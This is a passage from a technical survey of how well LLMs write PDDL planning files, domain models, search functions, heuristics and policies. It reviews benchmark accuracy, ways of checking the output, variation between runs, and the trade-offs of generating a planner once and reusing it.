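A few months later, Vyas, Graux and colleagues tested 20 models on about 13,000 of the pairs in *An Extensive Evaluation of PDDL Capabilities in Off-the-Shelf LLMs* (2025). The best model, Llama 3.1 405B, wrote an equivalent file about 32% of the time. In 2026, Dantas and colleagues still cited Planetarium's range of 24.8% to 34.2%, which came from 2024 models, as evidence that writing specifications is the main bottleneck for safe agents.

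Current models do far better. Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, gave three models a domain file and a description and had them write the task file. A program checked that the file was readable and fitted the domain, a planner solved it, VAL checked the plan, and an LLM critic compared the file with the description. If any check failed, the model could try again, up to three attempts in all. These are the final results when the prompt included one worked example:

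| Share of files | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planetarium: equivalent to the reference | 41.7% | 98.3% | 100% |
| Tasks with numbers or time: passed all checks | 73.3% | 96.7% | 100% |
| Tasks with numbers or time: same as the reference | 6.7% | 13.3% | 21.7% |

Each figure covers about 60 tasks, so Opus's perfect score is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 5%. The retries added little for the two strong models, which solved more than 96% of the Planetarium tasks at the first attempt.

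The low figure in the bottom row comes from a stricter test. No program exists to check equivalence in these domains, so Rosa and colleagues checked whether the objects, starting facts, goal and quantity to be minimised all matched the reference apart from names. A file that describes the task correctly but in a different way fails this test. The true accuracy therefore lies somewhere between the bottom two rows, but we cannot tell where from this study.

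The LLM critic did not reliably distinguish faithful files from unfaithful ones. Rosa and colleagues examined 24 files by hand and found 17 faithful to their descriptions and seven unfaithful. The critic had accepted nine of the faithful files and three of the unfaithful ones, so it was right in 13 of 24 cases, which is close to chance. Repairs could also make a file worse. In one set of domains, GPT-4.1-mini matched the reference on 66.7% of its first attempts but on only 56.7% of its final ones.

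The descriptions in these tests are also unusually precise, because researchers wrote them or generated them from templates to contain everything the file needs. Balyo and colleagues collected 90 more natural requests from employees of a game-testing company. More than half of these goals came from people who had never written PDDL. Half of the goals could not be expressed in the given domain, and for those the LLM was supposed to explain the problem instead of writing PDDL. Six models from 2025 were right on 92% to 96% of the goals.

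Each model wrote a PDDL goal for two to four of the 45 inexpressible goals. The planner then plans for a goal the tester did not ask for, and the test may appear to pass. Such mistakes were much more common before Balyo and colleagues added to the prompt a list of reasons why a goal might be inexpressible.

### Training a translator with a planner's verdicts

A smaller model can learn to translate descriptions into PDDL using a planner's feedback. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models*, built NL-PDDL-Bench for this purpose. It pairs about 460,000 descriptions with solvable task files from 13 domains, with up to 40 objects per task.

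Training has two stages. The model first learns to reproduce the reference files. It then trains on pairs of a reference file and a damaged copy, learning to make the reference more probable relative to the copy. A validator and Fast Downward select copies beforehand that are unsolvable or lead to much worse plans, so the planner does not have to run during training. When the trained model is in use, the planner does run, and the model gets up to five rounds of error messages to correct its file.

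With Llama 3.1 8B, most of the gain came from training, which raised the share of readable files that Fast Downward could solve from 9.7% to 80.1%. Adding the error messages raised it to 80.7%. With GPT-OSS-20B, training lowered the share from 37.5% to 29.7%, and the error messages only brought it back to 37.6%. Larger tasks remained difficult, and at the hardest level the planner succeeded only about 42% of the time even with the error messages.

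These figures measure solvability, so they do not show how many files are correct. NL-PDDL-Bench also measures how many facts the generated file shares with the reference, but a file with high overlap can still contain a serious mistake. The three-block task has six starting facts and two goal facts. A file that omits "B on C" from the goal shares seven of the eight facts with the reference, an overlap of 87.5%. It is solvable, but its plan achieves only one of the two goals. The trained Llama model's average overlap was 82.8%.

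Jiang and colleagues also compare their translation system with LLMs that write plans directly. On Logistics, their system succeeded on 78.0% of tasks, compared with 56.8% for the best direct planner, DeepSeek-R1. The real difference could be smaller, because a direct plan has to work on the original task, while the paper counts the translation system as successful if the planner just solves the file the model wrote.

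### When the LLM writes the actions too

Writing a domain model is harder than writing a task file, because the LLM has to work out the preconditions and effects of every action. Tantakoun, Muise and Zhu, in *Benchmarking LLM Pipelines for Natural Language to Automated Planning Models*, tested nine LLMs from 2025 or earlier on about 100 domains. When the LLMs wrote the whole domain at once, a PDDL parser accepted an average of 32.4% of the files. When they wrote one action at a time, it accepted 64.9%. Three rounds of error messages raised these figures to 87.0% and 93.3%.

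The content of the models' files was less accurate than the syntax. Tantakoun and colleagues scored the preconditions and effects from 0 to 100, counting both missing and unnecessary conditions as errors. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote readable files for 99% of the domains, but it scored 69.4 for preconditions and 75.8 for effects. The other models also scored lower on preconditions than on effects. Tantakoun and colleagues suggest that people usually state what an action does but leave its conditions implicit. For example, someone explaining how to stack blocks may never mention that a block must be clear before you pick it up.

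Error messages do not help with this. A parser can report an undeclared object or a wrong type, but it accepts a domain without `(clear ?b)` because that is valid PDDL. Even the type errors were hard to correct. In one of the step-by-step methods, three rounds of correction cut syntax errors from 203 to 42 but reduced type errors and similar faults only from 33 to 31.

Huang and colleagues try to do without an expert by having several copies of an LLM each write every action, then combining the different versions into many candidate models. With ten copies and four actions, this gives 10⁴ = 10,000 possible Blocksworld models. A separate neural network discards actions whose PDDL does not resemble their description, and the system keeps the models for which a planner finds a plan. This makes a solvable model much more likely, and it can preserve different readings of a vague request. For example,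 "Put the new books on the shelves" could mean using any free space or sorting the books by subject.

The planner would keep the faulty Blocksworld model, however, since it yields a plan. The error is therefore caught only if the network detects the missing precondition. Huang and colleagues train the network on correct actions altered by removing, adding, negating or moving a condition. This should help, but an action's similarity to a description doesn't prove that the action is right.

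### Writing part of the planner

In *Planning in the LLM Era*, Katz, Kokel and colleagues (2026) argue for using LLMs to build a planner instead of calling them for every task. An LLM can write PDDL, parts of a search program, or a complete strategy.

In Thought of Search, which Katz and others proposed in 2024, the LLM writes two functions in a language such as Python. The successor function takes a state and returns every state that one action can reach, and the goal test reports whether a state satisfies the goal. An ordinary search algorithm does the rest. Here is what the functions might look like for Blocksworld, with lifting and placing a block combined into one move:

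```
def successors(state):        # {"C": "A"} means that C is on A
    covered = set(state.values()) - {"table"}
    for block in state:
        if block in covered:
            continue          # another block is on top
        for place in list(state) + ["table"]:
            if place != block and place not in covered:
                yield {**state, block: place}

def is_goal(state):
    return state["A"] == "B" and state["B"] == "C"
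```

Earlier systems called an LLM to perform these two functions during the search. At one call per second, searching every arrangement of ten blocks could take over three years. Katz and colleagues explain that researchers therefore limited the depth and breadth of the search, so it was no longer sound or complete. Generated code can examine many thousands of states per second, so a full search becomes practical again.

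The guarantees now depend on the code. If `successors` returns exactly the legal moves, a sound and complete search stays sound and complete. If the LLM leaves out the two lines that skip covered blocks, the function has the same mistake as the faulty domain model, and the search builds the same ring of blocks in two moves. If the function omits a legal move, the search still returns only valid plans but may miss some.

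### A wrong heuristic costs time

An LLM can also write the heuristic, an approach that Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp presented for PDDL tasks at NeurIPS 2025. A bad heuristic cannot make a plan invalid, because the search still tests every precondition in the domain model.

If the LLM got the sign wrong, the heuristic would give the lowest estimates to the states furthest from the goal, and a greedy search would explore those states first. On the three-block task, which has only 22 states, the search would still find a valid plan almost at once. With 100 blocks, it might run out of time before finding one.

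Some mistakes in a generated heuristic do more than slow the search. If it gives a solvable state an infinite estimate, the search may discard that state, and if it overestimates, A\* may no longer guarantee an optimal plan. The code can also crash, run forever or change the state it is supposed to evaluate, which could make even a sound search return an invalid plan. Running the heuristic on a copy of the state, with a time limit, prevents most of these code failures.

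### General policies

A general policy is a program that solves every task in a domain without searching. In Blocksworld, for example, a simple policy is to take every tower apart and rebuild from the table. Tom Silver and colleagues had an LLM describe such a strategy in words and then turn it into code, using failures on test tasks as feedback. According to Katz and colleagues, this works very well in some domains, but in others the strategy itself is wrong, so improving the code doesn't help. A later method by Katharina Stein and colleagues has the LLM write the strategy as pseudocode and work through examples before writing the code, which catches some of these mistakes earlier.

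A policy doesn't use a search that would guarantee valid plans, so a validator should check each plan unless someone has proved the policy correct. The proof for the Blocksworld strategy is short. Each move in the first phase reduces the number of blocks resting on other blocks by one, so the phase ends with every block on the table. In the second phase, each block goes onto a finished, uncovered part of its tower. A full proof would also have to show that the code follows the strategy.

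The table compares what people need to check for each thing an LLM might write:

| The LLM writes | Check once | Check for each task | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task file | – | That the starting state and goal match the request | Every plan is valid for the file |
| The domain model | Every precondition and effect | The task file | Every plan is valid in the model |
| The successor function and goal test | That the code follows the rules | The starting state and any new goal | Every plan follows the code's rules |
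| A heuristic | That it runs safely and speeds up the search | Nothing, as far as validity is concerned | Every plan is valid in the domain model |
| A policy | The strategy and the code, ideally with a proof | The plan, if there is no proof | None without a proof or a validator |

A heuristic is the safest part for an LLM to write, but it requires a correct domain model. Having the LLM write the domain model or successor function saves more work, but the result needs much more careful checking.

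### Five runs, five programs

When a language model writes the planning model or the planner, the variation between runs comes from the writing rather than the planning. Smirnov, Joublin and colleagues (2024), in *Generating consistent PDDL domains with Large Language Models*, had GPT-4 write a domain and a task five times for each of five subjects. The first drafts of a Logistics model contained between 0 and 131 errors. For household tasks, GPT-4 defined three actions in one run and seven in another.

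*Write Once, Plan Many*, an October 2026 study of planners that work from images, shows that such variation persists in newer models. The success rates of some of its baseline methods had a standard deviation of 0.55 over five runs, the largest possible for five scores between 0 and 1. This occurs when two or three of the five programs solve every problem and the others solve none. GPT-5.6 Luna, for example, wrote three programs that solved every maze and two that solved none.

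The study's own method was far steadier and varied only in arranging furniture, where it averaged 89% with a standard deviation of 0.13. It also uses Luna, but gives it several ways to find its own mistakes. Luna writes one program that reads a scene from an image and another that redraws the scene, and a separate call compares the two pictures. Luna then writes a simulator of the task's rules, which tests the planner's plans and returns the errors. The resulting programs solved an average of 99.3% of new tasks across all 15 kinds of task, compared with 80.9% for programs that the stronger Astra wrote in one go. Without the rounds of correction to the planner, the method's average fell to 62.6%.

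Luna writes the simulator as well as the planner, so if it gets a rule wrong, both programs may contain the same mistake and agree with each other. The researchers therefore used independent checkers to measure success. The results suggest that shared mistakes were rare, but there were only 20 test tasks of each kind.

Variation in the programs a language model writes is easier to manage than variation in the plans it writes, because it ends when someone chooses a program. If 60% of programs work, five independent attempts will include at least one working program 99% of the time, and testing can identify it. The chosen program then behaves the same way on every run, as long as it makes no random choices and has enough time.

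### The case for writing planners once, and its limits

Katz and colleagues argue for generated planners on grounds of reliability and cost. An LLM that plans each task separately repeats the same work, and people have to check every answer. People can test, maintain and reuse a generated planner without calling the model again. In the study of visual planners, building a planner cost an average of 39 cents per kind of task, while having Astra write new code cost about 17 cents per task, so the reusable planner was cheaper from the third task of the same kind onwards.

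The reliability argument for generated planners is weaker than it was in 2024, because the best models now write valid plans for many tasks directly. For a single task whose plan someone can check, asking for a plan may take less effort than building a planner. Cost and repeated use still favour generated planners, most strongly when thousands of tasks share the same rules.

Many tasks given to software agents are less uniform. Katz and colleagues use the example of an agent that has to pay each of a user's friends. The number of friends is unknown until the agent looks them up, and whether a payment is possible may be unknown until the payment service responds. Classical PDDL assumes that the objects and the starting state are known beforehand. A policy written as code can handle such tasks better, because it can look something up, repeat a step for each result and react to errors. Katz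 and colleagues therefore consider policies the closest of these methods to realistic agent work, and suggest combining them with search where a task needs it.

When a game adds a new kind of door or an airline changes its refund policy, someone has to update the planning model and check it again. Until then, the planner will follow the old rules. Balyo and colleagues find this acceptable for games because their domain models need changing only after major updates. It would be less attractive for a business whose rules change every week.

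Checking also takes skilled work. Huang and colleagues cite an earlier project in which an expert needed 59 rounds of corrections to fix the actions of a single domain. But Smirnov and colleagues estimated that correcting a generated model takes minutes, while writing one from scratch takes hours. Their estimate came from a sample of corrections on small domains, and finding a missing precondition can take much longer than adding it.

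Most systems accept each new version of a planning model from the LLM without comparing it with the previous one, so a correction can introduce a new fault unnoticed. Katz and colleagues propose keeping several versions and searching among them systematically. This search needs tests that distinguish better models from worse ones, and checking only whether problems are solvable under a model is not enough.

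Plans that should fail are useful tests. In *Write Once, Plan Many*, the LLM has to supply a few short plans with its simulator, at least one of them illegal, and a separate call judges whether the simulator handled each correctly. One illegal plan would be enough to expose the faulty Blocksworld model, which accepts "pick up A" in the starting state of the three-block task when it should reject it.
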